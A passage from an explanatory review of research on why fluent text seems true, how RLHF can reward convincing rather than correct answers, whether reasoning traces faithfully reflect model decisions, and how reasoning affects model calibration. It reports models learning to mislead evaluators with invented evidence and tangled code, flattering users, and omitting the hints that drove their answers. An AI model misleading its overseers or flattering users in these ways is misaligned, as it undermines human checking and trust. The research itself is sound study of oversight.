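Ease of reading probably doesn't explain these results, since a sentence about brain areas is unlikely to make a paragraph easier to follow. People may instead treat a reference to a more basic science as a sign of a deeper explanation. But participants rated how satisfying the explanations were, and they knew the findings were real, so the experiments don't show that irrelevant detail would make them believe a false finding.

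### Why a good story can seem likely

In all these experiments, people could focus on one account and neglect others. Someone who sees only one side may not realise how much is missing. Temple Law School's *Of Course Half the Information Is Enough* describes an experiment in which people had to decide whether two schools should merge. Some read only the arguments for merging, others read only the arguments for staying separate, and a control group read both. People who read only one side were more confident in their decisions than the control group.

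People may also judge how probable a story is by how coherent it is. The psychologists Tešić and Hahn say simplicity is one feature that makes explanations more believable. In *Explanation-based decision making*, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1988) tested the effect of coherence by giving mock jurors the same evidence from a murder trial in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's was scattered among witnesses, 78% voted to convict. When the defence's evidence was in order and the prosecution's was scattered, 31% did. The difference came from how easily jurors could form the evidence into a story.

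Adding a detail can make a story more coherent while making it less probable, because the detail could be false. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of students chose the second, which fits her story better. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first.

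### What ten steps should do to confidence

An argument has the same weakness when its conclusion depends on every step. Suppose it has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and an error in one doesn't make errors in the others more or less likely. The chance that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each step in a 20-step argument independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct is 36%. For a ten-step argument to be 95% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable. A reader who checks each step, finds it very likely, and ends up 95% sure of the whole argument is much too confident.

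The calculation gives the chance that the argument is sound. The chance that its answer is right can be higher, because a faulty argument can still reach the right answer. On a question with four options, if a faulty argument picks the right one a quarter of the time, the answer has a 70% chance of being right (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25). The errors may also be related. If all ten steps rest on one doubtful assumption, they may tend to fail together, and the chance that all are right can be as high as 95%. If errors seldom occur together, that chance can be as low as 50%.

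A short answer to a problem may depend on the same ten steps as a long one without showing them, so writing the steps out doesn't create the risk that one of them is wrong. Seeing the steps should lower the confidence of a reader who hadn't realised how many had to be right, but it also lets the reader check them.

Adding steps that check other steps can make an argument more reliable, because the conclusion doesn't depend on the checks in the same way as it does on the other steps. Suppose a check finds and corrects four out of five errors in the ten-step argument and introduces none of its own. The reliability of each step then rises from 95% to 99%, and the chance that all ten are right rises from 60% to 90%.

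Reaching the same answer by a second method can help even more. Suppose two methods are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same answer one time in ten. Both are right 81% of the time, and they agree on a wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, so when they agree, the answer is right about 99.9% of the time. But if the second method repeats every mistake of the first, an answer they agree on is still right only 90% of the time.

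Extra reasoning steps justify extra confidence only if they could have revealed an error. In the earlier example of the driver's average speed, noting that 45 lies between the two speeds could not have revealed the mistake, but dividing the total distance by the total time would have.

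## When is fluency a good sign of truth, and is it one in AI text?

Fluency is evidence of truth when true statements read fluently more often than false ones do. This may be the case for much of what people hear and read, so it can be sensible to trust a statement that is easy to understand. Fluency is probably much weaker evidence in AI text, because a language model can write a false statement about as smoothly as a true one.

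### The case for trusting fluency

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defended the cue. For them, a cue is reliable if people who use it judge correctly more than half the time. They started from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a statement is true, given that it is fluent:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

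They considered only statements that a person has met before, and assumed that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) then cancel out. Since P(true) and P(false) add up to 1, the formula reduces to:

P(true | fluent) = P(true)

So if most of the statements a person has met are true, most of the fluent ones are true as well.

Reber and Unkelbach had no direct evidence on how many of the statements people encounter are true, but they gave reasons to expect that most are. People usually say what they believe. A fact also has one true version and countless false ones, so the correct height of the Great Pyramid should come up more often than any particular wrong height, unless one error spreads widely. In a study they cite, inaccuracies were rare (under 2%) in both Wikipedia and a professional database on cancer.

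The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the probability that a statement is true is the same before and after the reader notices its fluency. In Reber and Unkelbach's example, 90% of the fluent statements are true, and people accept 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Their d', the signal detection measure of how well they tell true from false, is therefore zero. They judge correctly 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), the same as someone who accepted a random 60%. Someone who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time.

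Fluency is more useful for separating statements a person has encountered from the many that nobody repeats. One of the paper's reviewers gave an example covering all possible statements. Suppose that one in 1,000 is true, and that true statements have a one in three chance of being fluent while false ones have a one in 1,000 chance. Fluency then raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to 25%. In this example, fluency is strong evidence of truth, even though most fluent statements are false.

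### Do true statements feel easier to read?

The assumption of equal fluency could be wrong. False statements may fit less well with what people already know and so be harder to process, which would help the defence. Reber and Unkelbach mentioned this possibility but knew of no evidence for it.

Five later experiments, with 712 participants in total, tested for such a difference. People rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false. They also found true calculations easier to read and to listen to than false ones. But in a large replication, the difference disappeared for statements whose truth the participants didn't know, so ease of reading went with what people believed rather than with what was true.

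These results help explain how people could come to associate ease with truth, since many of their everyday beliefs are correct. But they give no reason to think that ease is a sign of truth for unfamiliar claims, where readers most need help. A chemist may find a false statement about a reaction harder to read because it conflicts with what they know, but a reader who knows no chemistry would have no such warning.

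In Unkelbach's 2007 training experiment, people learned to treat ease of processing as a sign of falsehood. Readers might similarly learn to discount the polish of AI text if they found out often enough which answers were wrong.

### When false statements are fluent too

An example with invented figures shows how fluency can lose its value as a sign of truth. Suppose half the statements by human writers are true, and so are half of those by a machine. The human writers express 60% of their true statements and 40% of their false ones fluently, while the machine fluently expresses 95% of its true statements and 93% of its false ones.

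| | Human writers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fluent statement is true | 60% | 50.5% |
| Chance that a clumsy statement is true | 40% | 42% |
| Correct decisions if the reader accepts only fluent statements | 60% | 51% |

For the machine, the first figure is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.93), or about 50.5%. Clumsiness is still a mild warning sign, but only 6% of the machine's statements are clumsy. A reader who is used to the human writers and trusts the machine's fluent statements just as much would be overconfident by 9.5 percentage points.

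The machine's statements may still deserve trust for other reasons. If 90% of them were true, a fluent one would have a 90.2% chance of being true, but nearly all of that confidence would come from the machine's record rather than its fluency.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished prose used to be an imperfect sign of competence because writing it took education and editing, and that language models now let people produce it with almost no effort. In their experiment, 81 people rated fluent summaries, some true and some fabricated. When nothing indicated what evidence supported each summary, participants rated the fabricated ones 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could explain. The result fits the argument, but the study did not compare fluent summaries with clumsy ones, so it doesn't show that fluency misled anyone.

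Readers may also have less to compare. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) points out that a search engine returns several documents for the user to judge, while a chatbot combines its sources into one answer. The combined answer no longer shows differences in quality between the sources, which might have alerted a reader.

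### How training can reward convincing answers

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they think is better. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell which answer is right, they may choose the one that looks right.

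A simplified case, in which raters approve or reject single answers, shows when this becomes a problem. Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right, H the share of right answers that raters approve, and F the false acceptance rate. Then:

approval = *a* × H + (1 − *a*) × F

Suppose that half the answers are right, and that raters approve 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Raising the share of right answers to 60% would raise approval by one point, from 55% to 56%. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of those too, would raise it by five points. If raters instead approved 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the same gain in accuracy would raise approval by nine points. So training on approval favours accuracy when raters can check the answers, and persuasion when they can't.

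Raters do have preferences that conflict with truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters also reward confidence and penalise admissions of uncertainty, though it supports this with reasoning and examples rather than an experiment.

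### Testing whether RLHF makes errors more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first systematic test with human evaluators. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. The Llama model chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. Its rewards came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The Deepseek model received a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests.

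Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judgments that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
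| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but evaluators accepted many more wrong answers, even though they spent as much time as before or slightly more. When answering questions, the trained model argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. Training for approval made errors more convincing in both tasks, but it made only the arguments more coherent.

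A later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. It attributes much of the effect to major bugs. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482, so the model usually couldn't have determined the answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all. In the formula above, H and F were probably close, so accuracy earned little reward.

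Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time giving both models the full passage, and accuracy rose along with the reward. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, so the missing text may not account for the whole difference. They did not rerun the human evaluations or the other two training set-ups. Wen and his co-authors replied that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that real supervisors don't have time to check long documents either. The original experiment still shows that training can make errors more convincing when the reward depends on judges who can't check the answers, but it is weak evidence that a well-built system would do the same.

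In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them, between December 2024 and May 2025. In one experiment, a reward model picked whichever of at least 12 possible replies it predicted would change the person's opinion most. For two Llama 3.1 models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

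The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate. The inaccuracy may have been a side effect rather than the reason they were persuasive, since telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. Among models with the same training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness doesn't always come with lower accuracy.

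### Does a trace reveal what produced the answer?

RLHF mainly affects the text that people rate. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, without directly rewarding the content of the trace. This training may therefore do less to make the trace convincing. But it doesn't require the trace to be faithful, meaning an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

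Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models could write plausible reasoning for answers they had actually taken from irrelevant cues, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models, adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of its traces, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

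*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The hints pointed to wrong answers and changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Across types of hint, it ranged from 36%, when the model was told it had given the same answer before, to 79%, when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

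These rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same traces in a different way gave an overall figure of 83%. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient. Both studies still found many traces that gave other reasons for an answer and left out the hint.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 88% of traces but only 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

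Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. Each justification could read well on its own. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in these tests, but not always faithful.

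### Do right steps go with right answers?

Every step of a trace written in ordinary English is hard to check, so Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes instead. The models first wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search method, and then gave the path. A program could check each step against the rules.

Right answers often followed invalid traces. A model trained on one type of maze wrote valid traces for 88% of the normal-difficulty mazes it solved, but for only 52% of the much harder mazes it solved. The team then trained a second model further, rewarding only right answers. Their results, pooled over five types of maze, imply the following figures for that model.

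| | Right answers overall | Right answers after a valid trace | Right answers after an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 45% | 97% | 10% |
| After further training | 68% | 99% | 53% |

The figures for valid traces are high partly by definition, because the checker rejected any trace that led to a different path from the one in the answer. The last column, which covers invalid traces, is more informative. An invalid trace was at first a strong sign of a wrong answer, but after the further training, about half the answers with invalid traces were right.

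In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on mazes paired with traces from other mazes, which looked right but had nothing to do with the problem. It solved 83% of mazes like those in training, compared with 80% for a model trained on correct traces and 10% for one trained without traces. Its own traces were never valid, yet they contained fewer formatting errors than those of the model trained on correct traces, so good formatting did not indicate meaningful steps.

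The results were less clear for Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. The content of the traces did matter on one unfamiliar type of maze, where the model solved 99% after training on correct traces, 77% after training on mismatched ones and 78% after training without traces. Mazes are far simpler than most questions people ask, so the exact figures may not carry over to current reasoning models.

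The reasoning traces that help models most in training can also be hard for people to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about dates and events. DeepSeek R1's traces led to the most accurate answers for three of the four, but people rated them the hardest to follow. People rated traces built by a simple algorithm the easiest to follow, but these were among the least useful for training.

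### Why traces can still be informative

Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and others have replied that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be highly informative. As Young summarises the argument, a trace is useful if its content is a good guide to the behaviour that overseers care about, even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation.

This reply is most convincing for hard problems. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one go has to write down partial results and use them in later steps. If one partial result is wrong, the answer will probably be wrong too, and a reader who checks the arithmetic can find the mistake. The hint experiments test written reasoning where the model needs it least, because a model can follow a hint by copying a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

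But a model can rely on a trace without relying on its apparent meaning. The maze model trained on mismatched traces did far better than the one trained without any, even though its steps described the wrong maze. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depended on the content of their reasoning by cutting it short or adding mistakes to it, then checking whether the answers changed. The effect varied widely from task to task, so a trace may be a better guide on some kinds of problems than on others.

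## Does longer reasoning make a model's stated confidence better or worse?

Published results conflict, largely because researchers have made different comparisons. Reasoning models usually state better-calibrated confidence than similar non-reasoning models, at least on maths and science questions. Letting the same model reason for longer has improved its calibration on some tests and worsened it on others. Models also tend to be less confident after writing longer chains of thought, probably because they write more when questions are harder.

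### Three kinds of comparison

Some studies compare a reasoning model with a similar model that writes only a short chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models this way, and *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested five. The models in each pair differ in their training as well as in how much they write, so either could explain a difference in calibration.

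Giving one model several reasoning budgets avoids this problem. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did it with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models, most of them newer, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. However, a model may use much less reasoning than its budget allows.

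Researchers can also let a model choose how long to reason and check whether it is more or less confident when it writes more. Zeng and his co-authors also did this, as did Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*. The model stays the same, but the long and short chains come from different questions.

| Comparison | Study | Models | Result for calibration or confidence |
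|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and non-reasoning models | Yoon and colleagues | Six reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters | Reasoning models better in 33 of 36 settings |
| Reasoning and non-reasoning models | Zeng and colleagues | DeepSeek R1, R1-Distill-Qwen and others | Better on maths, science and logic, mixed on factual questions |
| Reasoning and non-reasoning models | Guan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek R1, o4-mini | Better, but open models still very overconfident |
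| Same model, different budgets | Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Overestimate of experts' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3% |
| Same model, different budgets | Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | Better on average, worse on questions always answered wrongly |
| Same model, different budgets | Hobor and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and six others | Severe overconfidence, with no significant change |
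| Same model, different budgets | Hiremath and Hiremath | Llama-3.1-8B | Overconfidence fell from 49 to 24.5 points |
| Natural length across questions | Zeng and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 and others | Longer chains went with lower confidence |
| Natural length across questions | Guan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek R1, o4-mini | Longer chains went with lower confidence |

AI companies have since released stronger models than any of these.

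### Reasoning models against other models

Yoon and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual knowledge, and the other four contain hard multiple-choice questions in maths and other subjects. The models worked out an answer, assessed their confidence in it, and picked one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

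The factual questions are especially informative because reasoning does little to improve accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 72.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model with the same base, was right 71.8% of the time. But the reasoning model was much less overconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the non-reasoning model, which chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers. The reasoning model's confidence was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.782 compared with 0.769.

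The count of 33 out of 36 settings is uncertain. In the three exceptions, a non-reasoning model had the higher AUC. The detailed results contain a fourth exception, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on one set of maths questions. The results also include identical figures for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, which suggests a copying error affecting six settings.

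A separate test of Qwen3 still supports the main finding. Users can switch this model's long reasoning on and off, so training can't explain the difference. When Qwen3 described its confidence only in words, switching on long reasoning lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

The size of the advantage depends on how researchers ask for confidence. When they asked for an exact probability instead of one of ten levels, the reasoning models still had a higher AUC in every pairing on both factual sets. But on NonambigQA, the harder of the two, the reasoning models' ECE was lower than their counterparts' in one pairing, higher in another and about the same in the other two.

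This may help explain why Zeng and colleagues, who asked for a percentage, got less favourable results on factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.702, compared with 0.623 for Qwen2.5-32B. The questions were also much harder, and both models got fewer than 8% right. The far larger DeepSeek R1 was better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3, with an ECE of 0.324 compared with 0.515.

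Across two sets of factual questions, the reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, declined to answer only 76, while Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492. The calibration scores leave out declined questions, which favours a model that declines questions it would get wrong. But even on the questions both models attempted, the reasoning model had a higher expected calibration error (0.640 against 0.591).

### When better answers improve calibration

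An overconfident model can become better calibrated without lowering its confidence if its accuracy improves. For example, if it gives 90% confidence to every answer and its accuracy rises from 10% to 60%, its ECE falls from 0.80 to 0.30.

Something like this happened in Zeng and colleagues' tests on AIME, a difficult maths competition. Qwen2.5-32B got 9.7% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.752, while the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 65.7% right and had an ECE of 0.240. If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 85% for the first model and 90% for the second. On that assumption, the reasoning model was a little more confident and far more accurate. Its AUC was also higher (0.813 against 0.695), so its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

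DeepSeek R1 seems to be both more accurate and less confident than V3 on factual questions. On questions that both models attempted, accuracy was 27.5% for V3 and 34.6% for R1, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.496 for V3 and 0.317 for R1. Assuming that ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, average confidence was about 77% for V3 and 66% for R1.

Differences in training can also push confidence the other way. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI company Cohere trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, by rewarding only correct answers. Both models reasoned before answering, with or without this training. After it, ECE rose in all eight tests, and AUC fell in seven. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9%, but its ECE rose from 0.248 to 0.400. The figures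 after training imply that the model claimed nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer.

Zeng's team, by contrast, found that models were usually better calibrated after similar further training than before it. So rewarding correct answers doesn't always affect confidence in the same way, and comparing a reasoning model with another model isn't enough to show that the reasoning caused a difference in calibration.

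### Alternatives and second thoughts

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of a chain of thought matter by editing R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and having the model answer again from the edited versions. In one version, they removed the passage where the model assesses its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed alternatives and second thoughts, leaving only the text that directly supported the final answer.

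| Trace given to the model | Right answers, TriviaQA | ECE | AUC | Right answers, NonambigQA | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and second thoughts | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
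| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing alternatives and second thoughts from the reasoning trace left the model's accuracy unchanged but made its calibration about as poor as with no trace. In one example, the original trace identifies Denmark as the country that awards the Order of the Elephant, but also considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway. The edited trace goes straight to Denmark in four sentences. It is probably easier to follow, but it no longer contains the signs that the model was unsure.

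Removing only the phrases of doubt also made the model overconfident, but it raised the AUC, which measures how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the model stated either 95% or 65% confidence in almost every case, and the 95% answers were usually right.

The editing shortened the traces as well as restructuring them, and Yoon and his co-authors tested only one model this way. Another experiment supports their view that the style of reasoning matters. They gave three non-reasoning models examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate, and ECE fell for all three on both factual sets. On TriviaQA, it fell most for GLM-4-32B, from 0.150 to 0.029, while that model's accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%.

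They also stopped traces at successive points, from beginning to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. Calibration improved steadily on most measures for the reasoning models, but it showed no consistent improvement for the non-reasoning models and sometimes got worse. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so better answers can't explain much of the improvement. But a model forced to answer mid-thought may give an unusually inaccurate confidence level, which would make the finished trace look better by comparison.

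Asking for more reasoning was less effective. When the researchers added "Wait," to the end of a finished reasoning trace and let the model continue, calibration did not reliably improve. They concluded that the quality of the reasoning probably matters more than its length.

### Overconfidence about climate statements

Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how confident experts were in 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The reports label many statements with the experts' level of confidence, from low to very high, and the researchers hid these labels from the model. The experiment is often cited as evidence that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, but it did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers.

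Overconfidence was measured by scoring the labels from 0 for low to 3 for very high and comparing the model's average prediction with the experts' average. The model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens. In a similar test, the model predicted how strongly an international cancer agency had rated the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer. Its overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% as the budget grew from 0 to 320 tokens.

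Suppose the experts have low confidence in a statement about future rainfall, and the model predicts "high". This counts as overconfidence even if the model would give "high" only a 40% chance of being the right label, which could be perfectly calibrated. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning made the model rate scientific claims as better supported than experts thought they were, but not that the model became too sure of its own answers. The effect is still worrying, and it resembles the experiments in which people found a hypothesis more likely after explaining why it might be true.

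The reported increases also come from the lower end of the budget range, which went up to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements didn't fall steadily either. It rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

### Confidence in answers that are always wrong

Mei and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their own answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning on five sets of questions. They conclude that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but accuracy and calibration both improved on average.

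The results varied between question sets. On GPQA, increasing reasoning from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, little changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose much more.

The researchers then looked only at questions that a model had answered wrongly at every level. On these, going from low to high raised ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because accuracy is zero by design, ECE here is simply the model's average confidence:

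ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |0 − confₘ| = average confidence

Any rise in confidence on these questions therefore counts as extra error, while a rise on questions that a model always answers correctly counts as an improvement. If confidence rose by 7 points on the always-wrong questions and by 15 points on the always-right ones, the model would have become better at telling them apart, but judging by the first figure alone, reasoning would seem to have only done harm.

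Even so, extra reasoning made o3-mini more confident in these answers without correcting them. We would need the other half of the comparison to tell whether its confidence became less useful overall. The results across all the questions are also somewhat concerning. With more reasoning, the models gave high confidence to a larger share of their answers, and the answers they gave 90–95% confidence were right less often.

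Mei's team also tried a second round of reasoning, in which a new session of the same model read the first trace and judged how likely its answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly increased the average ECE. Asking the model to look for flaws reduced ECE for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Estimates from newer models

Hobor and colleagues tested newer models than the other studies did, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked the models 400 questions about statistics on health, personality, jobs and pay, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. For each question, the models gave a best estimate and a range that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

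Across all models and levels of reasoning effort, the ranges contained the true value only 9–44% of the time. More effort widened the ranges relative to the estimates but did not make them contain the true value significantly more often. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with only 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

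Part of the apparent overconfidence may come from the questions' wording. At least some asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in survey research usually covers only the error from sampling a limited number of people and is narrow for a large survey. A model that interpreted the question this way would give a narrow range even if it was unsure of the figure.

The comparison between effort levels has another weakness, because the models did not always answer the same questions at each level. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed to give a usable answer to 88.8% of questions at low effort, mostly because it used up its budget before answering, but answered all of them at high effort. The few questions it answered at low effort tended to be easier. For Gemini 3 Pro, 21.5% of answers were unusable at low effort and none at high effort.

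Extra reasoning effort did improve some models' estimates. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 37% at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. Hobor and colleagues also cite OpenEstimate, an earlier study of six leading models in which changing the reasoning effort made little difference to the quality of similar estimates.

### A small study with inconsistent figures

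Longer reasoning mostly reduced overconfidence in Hiremath and Hiremath's tests, although they argue that too much reasoning can make models overconfident. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions and told it to answer directly, reason briefly, reason step by step, or reason at length while checking its work. Accuracy rose from 46% when it was told to answer directly to 74% when it was told to reason at length, and overconfidence fell from 49 points to 24.5. These figures imply that average confidence rose by only about 3 points, from 95% to 98%.

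Hiremath and Hiremath instead base their argument on ECE, which they report as 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with brief reasoning and 0.015 with the most reasoning. But ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers, so a model whose average confidence is 49 points higher than its accuracy must have an ECE of at least 0.49. The reported ECE figures must therefore be wrong or describe different answers.

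The study also had to discard more than half of the responses, often because they lacked a clear answer or a confidence number. Models may be more likely to leave out the number when they are unsure. The study is therefore weak evidence for any effect of reasoning length, though its accuracy figures fit the usual finding that reasoning helps with trick questions.

### Where more reasoning seems to help

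Larger reasoning budgets seem to improve calibration mainly when the extra reasoning can improve the answer. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, this happened on graduate-level science questions but not on SimpleQA, where a model needs to remember a fact. Predicting the IPCC's labels and estimating health statistics also depend heavily on information a model may lack. More thinking can produce more reasons for a guess without supplying that information.

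Lacombe and colleagues found that web access raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements from 45.0% to 88.3%. But the statements come from published reports, so the search may sometimes have found the hidden label itself. In a small test by Hobor's team, web access made two of the stronger models less accurate.

The pattern has exceptions. In the experiments that stopped traces partway, calibration improved on factual questions even though accuracy hardly changed. Trying to recall a fact and considering alternatives can provide information about the model's uncertainty, even if its answer stays the same.

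Finlay and colleagues measured this more directly by having a model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Reasoning widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers by 8.6 points, as it should if the changes in confidence were warranted. But the researchers had trained this model to give calibrated confidence both times. The result shows that a trace can contain useful evidence about whether an answer is right, but it doesn't show that an ordinary model will use that evidence.

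### Longer chains on harder questions

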